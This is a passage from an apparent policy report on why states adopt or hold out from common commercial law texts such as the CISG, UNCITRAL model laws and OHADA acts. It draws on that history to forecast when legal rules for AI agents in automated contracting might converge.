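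Even the United States and the United Kingdom, which share a legal tradition, have applied the model insolvency law differently. A summary of a comparison between the two countries (University of Oxford Faculty of Law, 2017) describes its main themes as "all politics is local" and "old habits die hard". American courts have used the model law to enforce foreign restructuring plans and court orders. In *Rubin v Eurofinance*, the English Court of Appeal enforced a New York court's judgment in 2010, but it relied on older English case law because it was unsure whether the model law covered enforcement. The UK Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2012.

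Courts have had more trouble dropping old habits when they apply the CISG. *Empirical Evidence of Courts' and Counsels' Approach to the CISG* (Schroeter 2014) traces one habit to a 1992 New York decision, which correctly said that there was "virtually no" American case law on the convention yet. In 1995, an appeals court repeated the remark without the word "American". It then reasoned that decisions on the Uniform Commercial Code, the domestic sales statute of the American states, could help wherever the two texts used similar language. Two courts were still repeating the remark in 2008, when there were already some 2,000 published court and arbitration decisions on the CISG worldwide. An American court that relies on domestic decisions in this way gives the convention's words their American meaning, which may not be the meaning a foreign seller expects.

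Schroeter also found signs of improvement, including a 2009 decision in which an American court said that federal courts had "little difficulty" applying the CISG. His evidence on judges consists mostly of illustrative cases, so it shows that courts read the CISG through domestic law but not how often. For most texts and most countries, nobody has counted such cases.

### Contracts that leave the common rules out

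The CISG applies automatically to most sales between companies in different member states, but article 6 lets the parties exclude it, and many lawyers recommend doing so. In a survey by Koehler and Guo (2008), 64.8% of the 108 lawyers who answered mainly excluded the convention. The share was 72.7% in Germany, 70.8% in the United States and 44.4% in China. Only ten respondents had never excluded it.

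Rates of exclusion vary widely in other surveys. *The Role of the CISG in U.S. Contract Practice* (Coyle 2016) reports that the share of lawyers who usually advise excluding the convention was between 55% and 71% in three American surveys from 2004 to 2007, between 45% and 73% in two German surveys, and 55% in an Austrian survey. The largest survey, the Global Sales Law survey of 2009, found much less exclusion. Of its respondents, 13% always excluded the convention, 32% sometimes did, and 55% rarely or never did.

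None of these figures is reliable. Spagnolo (2009) points out that one of the American surveys had only 47 answers to the relevant question. The Global Sales Law survey invited about 9,000 people and received 640 usable responses, and Coyle suspects that lawyers with no interest in the CISG ignored such surveys. That would make exclusion look rarer than it is.

Coyle therefore examined more than 5,000 contracts that companies had filed with the American securities regulator. American companies almost never chose the CISG. They often excluded it from contracts it could not have covered, such as purely domestic deals, which suggests that lawyers were copying a standard clause without thinking. Some companies that had once chosen the convention now had a policy of excluding it. Chinese solar companies, however, routinely chose it, perhaps because Chinese sales law resembles it.

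Unfamiliarity seems to explain much of the exclusion. Fitzgerald warned in *The International Contracting Practices Survey Project* that many American lawyers may be "defaulting to the wrong law" when a contract does not name a governing law. Lawyers also prefer the law they know best, which gives their side an advantage in a dispute.

Schroeter argues that companies avoid the CISG less than is often claimed. Merchants seem more open to it than their lawyers are, and the few who choose the governing law themselves show no strict preference for their own country's. European courts see a surprising number of sales contracts that expressly choose the CISG. The model sales contracts of the International Chamber of Commerce and the German chambers of commerce leave the CISG in place, but model contracts for particular trades often replace it with English law. Schroeter cautions against reading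 too much into CISG members' 75% share of world trade, since much of that trade falls outside it.

Courts also disagree about what counts as excluding the CISG. UNCITRAL's digest of decisions reports that several courts require a clear and unequivocal agreement, while others accept less. Many American judges have held that the CISG applies under a clause choosing New York law, since the treaty is part of the law of every American state. Yet one court treated a clause choosing Rhode Island law as enough to exclude it. Coyle found that American companies were often unaware that the convention could apply when they chose a state's law. *Exclusion on Whose Terms*, an article on these clauses, concludes that courts and arbitrators have not treated them uniformly.

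The number of reported cases is consistent with a convention that is widely adopted but lightly used. Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Empirical Study on CISG Litigation* (2024) describes research that found 392 published American decisions mentioning the CISG between 1988 and 2020, or about 12 a year, with a peak of 38 in 2013. Alper's *Empirical Findings CISG 2025* counts 231 reported cases worldwide for 2025, including several in which the parties had excluded the convention. Case counts are a rough guide at best, since most disputes settle and most arbitration awards stay private.

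### Whether partial likeness is enough

Defenders of harmonization can reply that trade does not need identical law. An exporter may care only whether a foreign court will enforce an arbitration award, not how the statute words the duty or how the judge reasons. If so, adopting a common text could lower costs even where wording and outcomes still vary, and the lower costs should increase trade.

Economists usually test this with gravity models, which predict trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them. If treaty members trade more than the model predicts, the treaty may be the reason. *How Important is State Enforcement for Trade* used this method on 157 countries over about half a century and found that membership of the New York Convention raised trade between members by about 15% to 38%. According to the study, this effect is modest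 compared with the common belief that trade depends on state enforcement, but it would be large for a single treaty.

Paniagua and a co-author estimated the effects of several trade law texts. They found that texts on arbitration and other private ways of settling disputes increased trade moderately, with arbitration having the largest effect. They found no such effect for agreements that do not deal with private dispute resolution, and the CISG fits that description.

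These results support the reply only for some texts. The New York Convention requires courts to do one fairly simple thing, and a company benefits even if courts differ on the details. A sales law has to cover dozens of questions about defects, delays and damages, and the parties can replace it with a national law that their lawyers already know. Partial similarity between sales laws may even be harmful if familiar words lead a foreign lawyer to expect a familiar result. The size of the trade effect is uncertain, since governments that are opening their economies may be more likely to join such treaties, and a gravity model can't easily separate the effect of the treaty from the effect of opening the economy.

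Adopting the same text can also have different effects in different places. Allen found that domestic companies took more disputes to international arbitration after their country enacted the arbitration model law. Five years after enactment, 39 countries whose legal systems were already weak scored about 0.05 lower on a 0-to-1 rule-of-law index than similar countries that had not enacted it. The 25 countries with strong legal systems showed no such decline. Allen attributes the decline to companies that stop pressing the government for better courts once they have access to arbitration. The estimate assumes that the index would otherwise have changed by the same amount in countries that enacted the law and those that did not. Nobody can check this directly, but a second method also found a decline.

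### What to count as convergence

A forecast for AI agent rules needs a definition of convergence that researchers can check and date. Matching wording would be a poor test because it would count South Africa's insolvency law during the years when it had no effect and leave out states that reach the same result in different words. Court outcomes are closer to what companies care about, but the evidence comes late and from few places. Thirteen years after UNCITRAL finished the insolvency model law, Mevorach found no cases from 11 of the 19 jurisdictions that had adopted it. Data on use are even scarcer, and they reflect lawyers' habits as much as the law.

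In the forecast, a state has converged once it has a rule in force that answers the common text's central question the same way the text does, whatever the rule's wording. For automated contracting, the question is to whom the law attributes an order placed by an automated system. A state that enacts the model law without its attribution rule does not count, but one that reaches the same answer through its own legislation does. The milestones for convergence are the 10th, 30th and 50th states to meet this test.

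There is no complete record of when each state met such a test for past texts, so we have to use adoption dates instead. For the arbitration law, Binder's coding suggests that these dates are a tolerable substitute, since at least nine in ten enacting states kept each key feature. The ICLRC comparison suggests more caution for electronic commerce. The definition also leaves out how judges apply a rule and how often companies contract out of it. Any date based on it will therefore probably be too early for a pump maker who wants to know when the same order would lead to the same judgment in both countries.

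## Why states adopt a common text or hold out

A government will adopt a common text only if it decides that doing so is worth the trouble. Adoption takes legislative time, requires lawyers and judges to learn new rules, and may remove an advantage that a local industry had under the old ones. An economic model of these drawbacks and the gains from adoption helps explain why the New York Convention has 172 parties and the Rotterdam Rules only five.

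### When adoption pays

Kozuka starts with two neighboring countries that each choose whether drivers keep left or right. Neither side is better, but cross-border traffic flows more easily if both choose the same one. In this example, each country gets 10 points if the rules match and loses 5 if they differ. The first number in each pair is country A's result.

| | B drives on the left | B drives on the right |
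|---|---|---|
| A drives on the left | 10, 10 | −5, −5 |
| A drives on the right | −5, −5 | 10, 10 |

Going from different rules to the same rule is therefore worth 15 points to each country. But the country that switches has to pay for changes such as new road signs and rebuilt junctions. If switching costs country A 4 points, A ends up with 6 instead of −5 and should switch. If it costs 20, A ends up with −10 and should keep its rule. Even a worthwhile switch may not happen, because each country gets the full 10 points if the other one switches, so each may wait for the other. Britain and Japan still drive on the left and continental Europe on the right, and Kozuka takes this as a sign that the gain is small compared with the cost.

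A country can also gain from adopting a common text that is better than its own law, whatever other countries do. Kozuka thinks the gain from sameness alone will rarely persuade a government to adopt a common text in commercial law. Companies can settle most differences between legal systems in their contracts, and an exporter doesn't have to pay for the same legal advice twice. Sameness matters more for rules on which country's law applies. If two countries' courts apply different laws to the same deal, each party will sue where it expects to win, and the judgments may contradict each other.

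The benefit of sharing a common text can grow with each state that adopts it, which economists call a network effect. Kozuka expects this effect to be strongest for procedural rules and gives the New York Convention as an example. The convention commits states to enforcing foreign arbitration awards, so it is worth more to a country's exporters when more of their customers' countries have joined.

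Kozuka doesn't calculate when a state should adopt, but a simple threshold follows from these elements. If every state starts with its own rule, then:

gain from adopting = q + gn − c

q is how much better the text is than the state's present law (negative if it is worse), g is the gain from each other state that already uses the text, n is the number of those states, and c is the burden of switching. The state gains from adopting the text once the total is above zero.

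Suppose g is 1 and c is 30. A state with a q of 35 should adopt at once, even if it is the first. A state with a q of 10 should wait until more than 20 others have adopted, and one with a q of −20 should wait for more than 50. If the text stalls at 36 parties, as the Hamburg Rules have so far, the third state will never adopt, although it would have joined a text with 60. Only a state with a q below −162 would refuse even if all 192 other UN members had adopted.

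Whether a state adopts late or never adopts can thus depend on what other states do. This is one reason texts with equally slow starts can end up with very different numbers of parties. A government may also adopt before its threshold is reached if it expects many others to follow, or hold off afterward if it expects a better text soon.

A state may even have reason to adopt a text that is worse than its own law. In another of Kozuka's examples, country A has a good sales law. Country B's law is bad for trade overall but very generous to sellers in rare circumstances, perhaps because it excuses them too easily from delivering. These circumstances arise in 1% of sales. The average gains from a sale are:

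| Law that governs the sale | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A's law | 298 | 502 | 800 |
| Country B's law | 307 | 198 | 505 |
| Common text | 299 | 302 | 601 |

A seller with enough bargaining power will insist on country B's law, because the seller gains 9 points from it while the buyer loses 304. The buyer could pay the seller to accept country A's law. If country A has many buyers and few sellers, it may join the common text to spare its buyers that payment. With these numbers, the common text raises the total gain only if sellers would otherwise get country B's law in more than about two-thirds of sales, so this motive probably applies to few texts.

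### Cheaper credit for airlines

The Cape Town Convention of 2001, a UNIDROIT treaty on loans secured on aircraft and other mobile equipment, offers an unusually clear gain. A bank that finances an aircraft wants to be able to take it back if the airline stops paying. Where courts are slow or protect local airlines, the bank charges more or refuses to lend. The convention lets the bank and the airline agree in advance on remedies that don't require a long court case. The airline gives up some judicial protection in return for easier access to credit.

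According to Kozuka, the working group behind the convention commissioned economic research on how large the benefits would be and how lenders, borrowers and the public would share them. When delegates objected to a provision, the drafters took the unusual step of letting states opt out of it instead of looking for vaguer wording that everyone could accept. They expected airlines and lenders to recognize the value of a clear text and to press their governments to join.

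Governments that help finance aircraft exports then added a direct reward. They agreed to cut the risk premium on their loans and guarantees by up to 10% for airlines in states that join the convention and make certain declarations. The discount applies only to the premium, so it saves a small part of an aircraft's price. But the saving goes to a few large companies that know exactly what it is worth. More than 80 states have joined the convention in 25 years, compared with 65 for the CISG at the same age.

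Kozuka cautions that the drafters' research compared the convention with existing national laws, not with a softer version that more states might have accepted. If network effects are large, a compromise text with more parties could have produced more total benefit. The convention's wide adoption makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The drafters' approach is also hard to copy, because few trade texts offer a discount to an industry as small and well organized as aviation.

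### Carriers, cargo owners and three sets of rules

Sea transport shows what happens when states disagree about which rule is better. Paul Stephan's *The Futility of Unification and Harmonization in International Commercial Law* (1999) traces the split to the nineteenth century, when shipping lines used standard contracts that excluded most of their liability for lost or damaged goods. In 1893, the United States imposed obligations that carriers could not contract out of, and other countries threatened to follow with different rules. A carrier's liability would then have depended on which country's court heard the dispute, so carriers also had a reason to want a common text.

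The Hague Rules of 1924 were a compromise between carriers and cargo owners, and many states adopted them. The Hamburg Rules of 1978 favored cargo owners more. In the model, q was positive for countries that mainly send goods on foreign ships and negative for countries with large merchant fleets. A state that left the Hague Rules for the Hamburg Rules also lost uniformity with every state that stayed. If m states use the old text, the gain from switching is q + g(n − m) − c, which can be negative even for a state that prefers the new rules. Kozuka observed in 2007 that sea transport had never recovered the uniformity it lost.

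The Rotterdam Rules of 2008 were an attempt to restore it. Block-Lieb (2020), in *A Sociology of International Commercial Law*, draws on 12 years of research at UNCITRAL with the sociologist Terence Halliday to explain how the delegates reached agreement. The American delegation wanted companies with large shipping contracts to be able to opt out of many of the mandatory rules, because American law already gave them that freedom. Many delegations objected, including those of the most powerful carrier nations. A group of African states demanded higher limits on carriers' liability than those in either of two earlier conventions.

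The two sides made a deal at a weekend meeting that the American delegation organized. The African states accepted the opt-out and the United States accepted the higher limits, although China had made its disapproval clear. Block-Lieb explains the American choice by the convention's requirement of 20 ratifications, towards which each small African state would count as much as China.

The deal let the delegates finish the text, but too few states have ratified it. Four of the five parties are African and the fifth is Spain. Neither the United States nor China has joined. Every ratification counts equally towards entry into force, but the benefit of shared rules grows more when the state joining trades heavily with the others. A large trading nation therefore has little reason to give up its existing rules for a convention that binds only a few small ones.

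Kozuka concludes from such cases that compromise wording hides policy conflicts without resolving them, and that drafting bodies should choose subjects on which states want similar things. This advice is easier to give in hindsight, because a known disagreement does not always prevent adoption. UNCITRAL could see that carriers and cargo owners disagreed, but they had also disagreed before 1924, and the Hague Rules still spread widely.

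### Why Britain has stayed out of the CISG

The United Kingdom is not among the 97 parties to the CISG, 46 years after a diplomatic conference approved the convention. The model plausibly explains why. English sales law has a long record of decided cases, while Kozuka notes that a uniform law starts with few decisions to show how courts will read it. Traders in other countries also use English law, and the standard contracts for some goods specify it instead of the CISG. English law therefore has its own network of users, and British lawyers and courts would lose business if traders left it.

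A government can also stay out of a convention without a strong reason. If no industry demands the convention and Parliament has more urgent bills to pass, the government's inaction looks the same from outside as a deliberate refusal.

Britain's absence suggests that the network effect of a sales convention is weak. If each new party made the CISG noticeably more attractive, 97 parties should have had some influence on Britain by now. The effect may be weak because companies can exclude the convention from their contracts, so a British exporter gains little from having it as the default rule.

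Britain has been more willing to join a much narrower convention. EAPIL's *UK MoJ Consultation on the Singapore Convention* (2025), a notice from an association of private international law scholars, reports that the United Kingdom signed the Singapore Convention on Mediation in May 2023. The justice ministry then asked specialists how the country should implement it, with replies due by 15 October 2025. The convention covers only enforcement and does not change English contract law. One country's behavior is weak evidence, but it fits Kozuka's expectation that states will accept common procedures more readily than replacements for their substantive law.

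### What large samples of treaties show

After the fact, it is easy to explain why a particular state adopted a common text or held out. Researchers can test whether the same explanation holds elsewhere by comparing many treaties, though most of their data come from investment and environmental agreements.

In *Delayed Ratification*, Haftel and Thompson (2011) used survival analysis to study how many months bilateral investment treaties took to go from signature to entry into force. Their data covered 2,595 of these treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors, between 1959 and 2007. The treaties resemble one another closely, so differences in speed reflect the countries more than the texts. By 2007, 78% had entered into force, more than nine in ten of them within five years of signature.

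Treaties took much longer to enter into force when they needed parliamentary approval. Haftel and Thompson scored each country from 0, where the government can ratify alone, to 3, where at least one chamber must approve by more than a simple majority, and used the higher score in each pair of countries. Their statistical model predicts that almost all treaties enter into force within five years at a score of 0, but only about half do at a score of 2, where two chambers must each approve by a simple majority.

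Other political obstacles, such as opposition parties, courts and regional governments, also slowed ratification, but the size of the effect is unclear because the reported figures are hard to reconcile. In one presentation of the results, the share of treaties in force after five years falls from about 50% to 25% as these obstacles increase from below to above average. In another, a similar increase lowers the rate of entry into force by only about 8%.

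Countries with larger economies ratified faster, which Haftel and Thompson attribute to their governments having more staff to spot problems before signing. Allies were about 11% more likely than other pairs to bring a pending treaty into force at any given time. Surprisingly, the amount of foreign investment a country sent or received made little difference, probably because governments consider the economic gain when they decide which treaties to sign, and domestic politics then determines how long ratification takes.

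Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, also examined the content of treaties. They used data on about 160 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000 to see whether countries that had not yet ratified a treaty did so in each year. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. The odds of a country ratifying a treaty in a given year were almost 24% lower if the treaty was hard.

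Their findings on parliaments only partly match those of Haftel and Thompson. The odds of ratification were about a third lower where a treaty needed a parliamentary supermajority than where the government could ratify alone. Requiring a simple majority made no clear difference. This matters for the choice between conventions and model laws, since a legislature can usually enact a model law by simple majority even if the constitution requires a supermajority for a treaty.

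By contrast, treaties that promised developing countries financial or technical help had roughly 70% higher odds of ratification than treaties that promised none. In the model's terms, assistance lowers the cost of switching.

In the study, other countries' decisions had the largest effect on whether a country ratified a treaty. In an average year, a country had less than a 1% chance of ratifying a given treaty still open to it. That chance was about 10 percentage points higher for a treaty with the most ratifications in the data than for one with none. The share of countries in the same region that had ratified made nearly as much difference.

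*The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022) reviewed the statistical literature on environmental treaties and found several other studies in which countries' decisions to ratify influenced one another. In one sample of 258 agreements, a country's probability of ratifying rose by as much as 80% if all its neighbors had ratified. In a study of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, other countries' decisions shortened the average time to ratification by 12%, or 208 days. This influence seemed to work mainly through economic dependence and trade.

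These results fit a network effect, but other explanations are possible. Neighbors may respond to the same pollution, election cycle or campaign. They may also follow a powerful state. The United States and the European Union took opposite sides on the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms. Bellelli and colleagues report that countries tended to side with whichever of the two they depended on more.

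The evidence on strict obligations is also less settled than Spilker and Koubi's result suggests. A study of 200 environmental treaties in the same review found that tighter obligations reduced participation but that monitoring and enforcement did not. The pattern may be different for trade conventions. A country that stays out of an environmental treaty still enjoys the cleaner air, but if it stays out of a trade convention, its exporters can't count on the enforcement promised to members. Trading partners can also retaliate against a state that breaks its commitments, so Spilker and Koubi expect their findings to apply less well to trade.

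Involving more countries in the drafting may also encourage adoption. Elsig and Milewicz's *The Politics of Treaty Signature* tested this on 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. For 13 prominent treaties, the study could count each country's negotiators, and each additional negotiator made signature between 1.5% and 5.3% more likely. It found no robust effect on ratification. Diplomats who helped draft a text apparently persuade their governments to sign it, but have much less influence over their parliaments. The study leaves out private law conventions, so the effect could differ for those.

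Outside advice can lead governments to adopt a rule even when most countries don't use it. Seventy-four countries have investment laws that mention arbitration between foreign investors and the state, and 42 of these laws consent to arbitration in advance, so investors can bypass the national courts. No developed country has given this consent in its domestic law. But specialist units at the World Bank described advance consent as international best practice, and technical assistance from the Bank's investment advisory service is an exceptionally strong predictor of whether a country's law includes it. This may be partly because governments that already wanted such a law asked for help writing it.

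Stephan suggests that an international text let countries turning to market economies in the 1990s borrow foreign law without appearing to give up their independence. They needed commercial law quickly and could have copied that of England or New York, but few were secure enough in their national identity to do so openly.

### Vague texts and captured texts

Most of these researchers take the text as given and ask why states accept or reject it. Stephan argues that the drafting process tends to produce poor texts. He agrees that traders benefit from lower "legal risk" (uncertainty about which rules will govern a deal), but he thinks a law can put too much emphasis on certainty. A law that canceled every sale after a late delivery would be perfectly clear, but many traders would have to negotiate exceptions to it.

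His main argument begins with two American organizations that draft model statutes for the states, the American Law Institute and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The legal scholars Robert Scott and Alan Schwartz call them private legislatures. In each, a small group of experts writes a draft, and a larger body that knows much less about the subject approves it. The experts usually work on one project at a time, so they can't trade support across projects. They also want something to show for their effort.

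Members of the larger body often rely on industry groups to tell them what a draft would do. If only one organized group cares about the subject, it can get precise rules that benefit it. If strong groups disagree, the drafters, who still want to finish, choose wording that doesn't clearly hurt anyone and leave the hard questions to judges. Stephan thinks UNCITRAL, UNIDROIT and the Hague Conference work in much the same way. Their texts may increase legal risk, because a vague international standard replaces national rules that courts had already made precise. In a summary of the article, Stephan proposes giving companies more freedom to choose which national law governs their contracts.

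Stephan's evidence for his theory is limited. He examines six prominent texts, including the CISG and the Hague and Hamburg Rules, and acknowledges that his survey is neither comprehensive nor systematic. One of the six, the insolvency model law, was only two years old at the time and had no effect anywhere. Its later record gives his theory mixed support. Mevorach found that courts agreed almost completely on recognizing foreign bankruptcies, but they differed widely where the text left them discretion.

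Block-Lieb does not mention Stephan in her essay, but her research with Halliday tests several of his assumptions. She and Halliday observed UNCITRAL's working groups on insolvency, sea transport and secured loans, interviewed participants and analyzed attendance records. Between 545 and 903 people attended each group at least once, but only about 20 in each came regularly and belonged to delegations that also came regularly. Nearly all of these regulars were lawyers, and most of the state delegates among them came from rich countries.

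This supports Stephan's description of lawmaking by a few specialists. Block-Lieb's account also gives some support to his concern about capture. Industry groups such as the Commercial Finance Association took part, while no consumer organization attended the groups on insolvency or secured loans. The International Labour Organization attended the insolvency group once.

But the delegates were under political direction, contrary to Stephan's assumption. The American delegation told the others that it could not accept less than US law already provided. It obtained what it most wanted in all three groups, though it had to concede other points. Australia, France and Germany won exceptions for their own systems. Stephan ruled out trades between separate projects, but the deal over the Rotterdam Rules shows that delegates can trade support within a single project. The deal also shows that strong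 disagreement doesn't always lead to vague wording, since the higher liability limits were specific.

Block-Lieb and Stephan disagree most about flexible drafting. Block-Lieb reports that delegates often overcame objections by making a rule optional. The Rotterdam Rules, for example, let states decide whether to accept the chapters on courts and arbitration. Stephan considers drafting that avoids hard choices a failure to harmonize, while Block-Lieb considers it a practical way to reach agreement and make later adoption easier.

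*Incrementalisms in Global Lawmaking* (Block-Lieb and Halliday, 2007) also defends modest texts, arguing that an international body gains authority by setting small goals and meeting them, and that states can move from weak rules to stronger ones. It relies mainly on the insolvency model law as evidence, because many experts had doubted that countries could agree on anything in such a sensitive area. UNCITRAL began with cooperation between courts and later produced a guide to the content of national insolvency laws.

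The adoption record doesn't clearly favor either side. Almost every state has joined the New York Convention, which is precise about its central duty, while very few have joined the Rotterdam Rules, which contain many options. The CISG has many parties, but companies often exclude it, as Stephan would expect of a text that is easy for states to accept and of little use to traders. His theory may therefore be better at explaining why adoption sometimes changes so little than at explaining which texts states adopt.

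Interest groups can also obstruct a common text after it is drafted. Linarelli (2002) considers how domestic groups capture national lawmaking and block international improvements. On that view, a text may stall because it threatens an industry's position, even if it is better than the law it would replace.

### Which explanations have the best evidence

The ranking below reflects the strength of the evidence, not the size of each effect. The statistical studies are strongest on what happens after a government signs a treaty, and less informative about texts such as the CISG, which most parties joined without signing first. The quality of a text and the needs of an industry may matter more than their low ranks suggest, because nobody has measured them across a large sample of trade texts.

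| Rank | Factor | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Difficult approval procedures at home | Slower or less likely ratification in two large samples | A simple-majority requirement had no clear effect on environmental treaties |
| 2 | Adoption by other states, especially neighbors | Similar results in several environmental studies | States may be responding to the same events or to a powerful partner |
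| 3 | Strict obligations | Lower odds of ratification across 220 environmental treaties | Studies disagree about enforcement, and trade may differ |
| 4 | Government capacity and political ties | Faster ratification of investment treaties | Bilateral treaties only |
| 5 | Outside advice and assistance | Strong link between World Bank advice and arbitration clauses | Governments that want a law may seek the advice |
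| 6 | Conflict between organized interests | The split in sea transport since 1978 | One field, with no comparison group |
| 7 | A gain that an industry can measure | The Cape Town Convention | One convention in an unusually concentrated industry |
| 8 | Vague or captured drafting | Stephan's six texts | Both successful and failed texts fit the description |

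## Procedures that spread common rules faster

Most trade texts spread slowly because each legislature acts on its own, and difficult domestic approval procedures seem to cause much of the delay. Some common rules have spread faster. In a few cases, one decision covered many countries. In others, an outside bargain pushed legislatures to act at about the same time, or the rules needed no legislation.

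### One vote for seventeen countries

OHADA, the Organization for the Harmonization of Business Law in Africa, has 17 member states, mostly in West and Central Africa. They have given a council of their ministers the power to pass business laws, called uniform acts, for all of them without a vote in any national parliament. An act passes if at least two-thirds of the member states attend and every state that votes approves it, and abstentions do not block it (OHADA, 2016). Under the treaty's 2008 revision, OHADA must publish an act within 60 days, and it normally enters into force 90 days later. It then overrides both earlier and later national laws.

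On 10 September 2015, OHADA's council passed an insolvency act based on UNCITRAL's model law. According to UN Information Service's *OHADA Enacts Legislation Based on UNCITRAL Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency* (2015), the 17 OHADA states joined 23 earlier jurisdictions in one step, and the act was to take effect within five months. UNCITRAL now lists 62 states for the model law. Without those 17, it would have reached its 30th state in 2017, only two years later than it did. But it would still have only 45 states today, whereas it actually reached its 50th in 2018.

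The bloc matters even more for mediation. UNCITRAL lists 33 states with laws based on its 2002 mediation model law, and 17 of them were added through a single OHADA act. The other 16 had all legislated by 2013. OHADA passed its act on 23 November 2017, and it entered into force less than four months later, on 15 March 2018, according to OHADA's *Current Uniform Acts*.

The procedure shortens the time between the first member's adoption and the last, but the members can still be slow to start. OHADA acted on insolvency 18 years after UNCITRAL finished its text, and on mediation after 15. It has 11 uniform acts in force 33 years after its founding. None covers electronic commerce, and Togo is the only one of the 17 members on UNCITRAL's list for its model law on that subject. *Analyse de la nécessité de l'harmonisation des règles du commerce électronique* (2025) considers whether OHADA should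 draft such an act, and notes that liability to online consumers for automated algorithms has become a pressing question.

A uniform act also can't create the practices it relies on. The law firm Jones Day expected the mediation act's success to depend on each member's efforts to develop mediation, for example by encouraging judges to send litigants to a mediator (*OHADA's 17 African States Adopt the Uniform Act on Mediation*, 2017). Few groups of states will hand over lawmaking power. Besides OHADA, the main example is the European Union, whose regulations apply directly in 27 countries.

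### Uniform laws inside a federation

In a federation, the states or provinces often control contract law, so the same problem of separate legislatures arises within one country. In the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, the American drafting body that Stephan criticized, commissioners from every state agree on a text and then take it to their own legislatures.

Their Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 spread fast. It gives electronic records and signatures the same force as paper ones and covers contracts that computers form. On UNCITRAL's list, two US jurisdictions enacted it in 1999, 22 in 2000 and 16 in 2001. Those 40 were 38 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. Of the states that had not yet enacted it, 46% did so in 2000 and 54% in 2001. Among countries, the adoption rate for the model law behind the act has averaged a little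 over 2% a year.

Canada's provinces and territories moved at a similar speed. Eleven of the 13 had legislation by the end of 2001, most of it based on a uniform act that Canadian drafters had finished in 1999.

American states moved quickly partly because of a federal law. In June 2000, Congress passed a statute on electronic signatures that displaced conflicting state law but let a state substitute its own rules by enacting the uniform act as the commissioners had written it. State legislatures therefore had a reason to enact it soon and without changes. The federal law also reduced the harm when states delayed. Washington state didn't enact the uniform act until 2020 and Illinois until 2021, and New York still hasn't, but companies in all three could use electronic signatures throughout.

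Without such pressure, the same drafters and legislatures can be slow. The commissioners finished a Uniform Mediation Act in 2001, and UNCITRAL lists only 12 US jurisdictions that have enacted it, the latest in 2013. The 2000 burst of enactments is therefore weak evidence that federations generally harmonize quickly, and better evidence of what happens when a higher authority sets a default and leaves states a standard text as an easy way to avoid it. No such authority exists above countries, and UNCITRAL's total counts the United States as one adoption however quickly its states act.

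### Trade agreements and the Commonwealth model law

A trade agreement can make a common text part of a bargain. The parties negotiate a clause on electronic commerce along with tariffs and market access, and each ratifies the whole package. A government that ignores the clause breaks a promise to its trading partners. For example, article 14.5 of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which 11 countries signed in March 2018, requires each party to keep a legal framework for electronic transactions consistent with the principles of either UNCITRAL's 1996 model law or its 2005 convention.

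The clause seems to have changed little. Eight of the 11 signatories are on UNCITRAL's list for the model law, and all eight had passed their laws before they signed. The other three, Chile, Japan and Peru, are still not on it. They may well comply anyway, since a country can follow the "principles" through a statute that UNCITRAL does not count. The clause probably does more to stop a government from abandoning the common rules than to make it adopt them.

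Countries have made weaker commitments to newer texts. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of June 2020, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore promised only to "endeavour" to adopt the model law on electronic transferable records. Singapore passed such a law the following year, but a duty to endeavour is very hard to enforce. Clauses that name particular texts also become outdated. Both agreements predate the 2024 model law on automated contracting, and adding it would require a new negotiation.

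The Commonwealth, an association of 56 countries with mostly British legal roots, uses a gentler method, giving its members a ready-made statute in a familiar drafting style. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the Commonwealth's 2002 model law on electronic transactions gave members a consistent way to enact UNCITRAL's electronic commerce law. Forty-six of the 56 members (82%) are now on UNCITRAL's list for that law, compared with 42 of the other 137 UN members (31%). Thirty-four of the 46 have a listed date after 2002, although a few of those, such as Australia and Singapore, had older statutes.

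The template does not account for all of that large gap. Commonwealth countries also share a legal language, borrow from each other's statutes and often received technical help from other organizations.

In September 2025, the Commonwealth replaced the 2002 text with a Model Law on Digital Trade. According to Slaw, it combines UNCITRAL's later work on electronic signatures, transferable records, digital identity and automated contracting in a single statute. Several UNCITRAL texts include a test for whether a system is reliable, and the model law puts the factors they share in one section. The model law comes with a guide for legislators, and the Commonwealth Secretariat hopes to help members with the drafting.

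Combining the texts could help spread rules for AI agents. Few parliaments are likely to make time for a bill on automated contracts alone, but one that wants electronic bills of lading might enact the automated contracting provisions along with them. It could just as easily enact only the chapter it wants. Governments can lag behind even when the template is familiar. Canada, for example, has adopted none of UNCITRAL's electronic trade model laws after the first.

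### Silence as consent

Technical rules need frequent updating, and a treaty that requires ratification of each update soon falls behind. The 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), for example, required two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment, and the amendments of the late 1960s did not get enough acceptances. The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance for most technical rules. A committee of governments approves an amendment and sets a deadline for objections, normally at least a year away. After that date, the amendment binds every party that has not objected, unless the objectors make up more than a third of the parties or control at least half the world's merchant tonnage.

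After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure for new security rules for ships and ports. They approved the rules in December 2002, and the rules took effect on 1 July 2004, less than 19 months later. The CISG, by comparison, took eight years to bind its first parties.

Parties to a 1958 UN agreement adopt vehicle regulations by a similar procedure. In the version published in United Nations (2016), a committee of all the parties approves a draft regulation, and the Secretary-General sends it to their governments. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. A government that objects, or says it will not apply the regulation yet, is not bound by it, but the others can still adopt it. A government that applies the regulation can stop later with a year's notice.

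Most amendments draw no objections during the six months. The Secretary-General circulated changes to a vehicle noise regulation on 11 July 2025, no party objected, and the changes became binding on 11 January 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Amendments to the regulation on driver-assistance systems went through the same procedure (United Nations, 2025).

Under the agreement, parties that apply a regulation also recognize each other's vehicle approvals. A party may keep its own national standard as long as it accepts the UN approval as an alternative. This makes joining easier, because a government doesn't have to rewrite its own law.

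### Rules for vehicles that drive themselves

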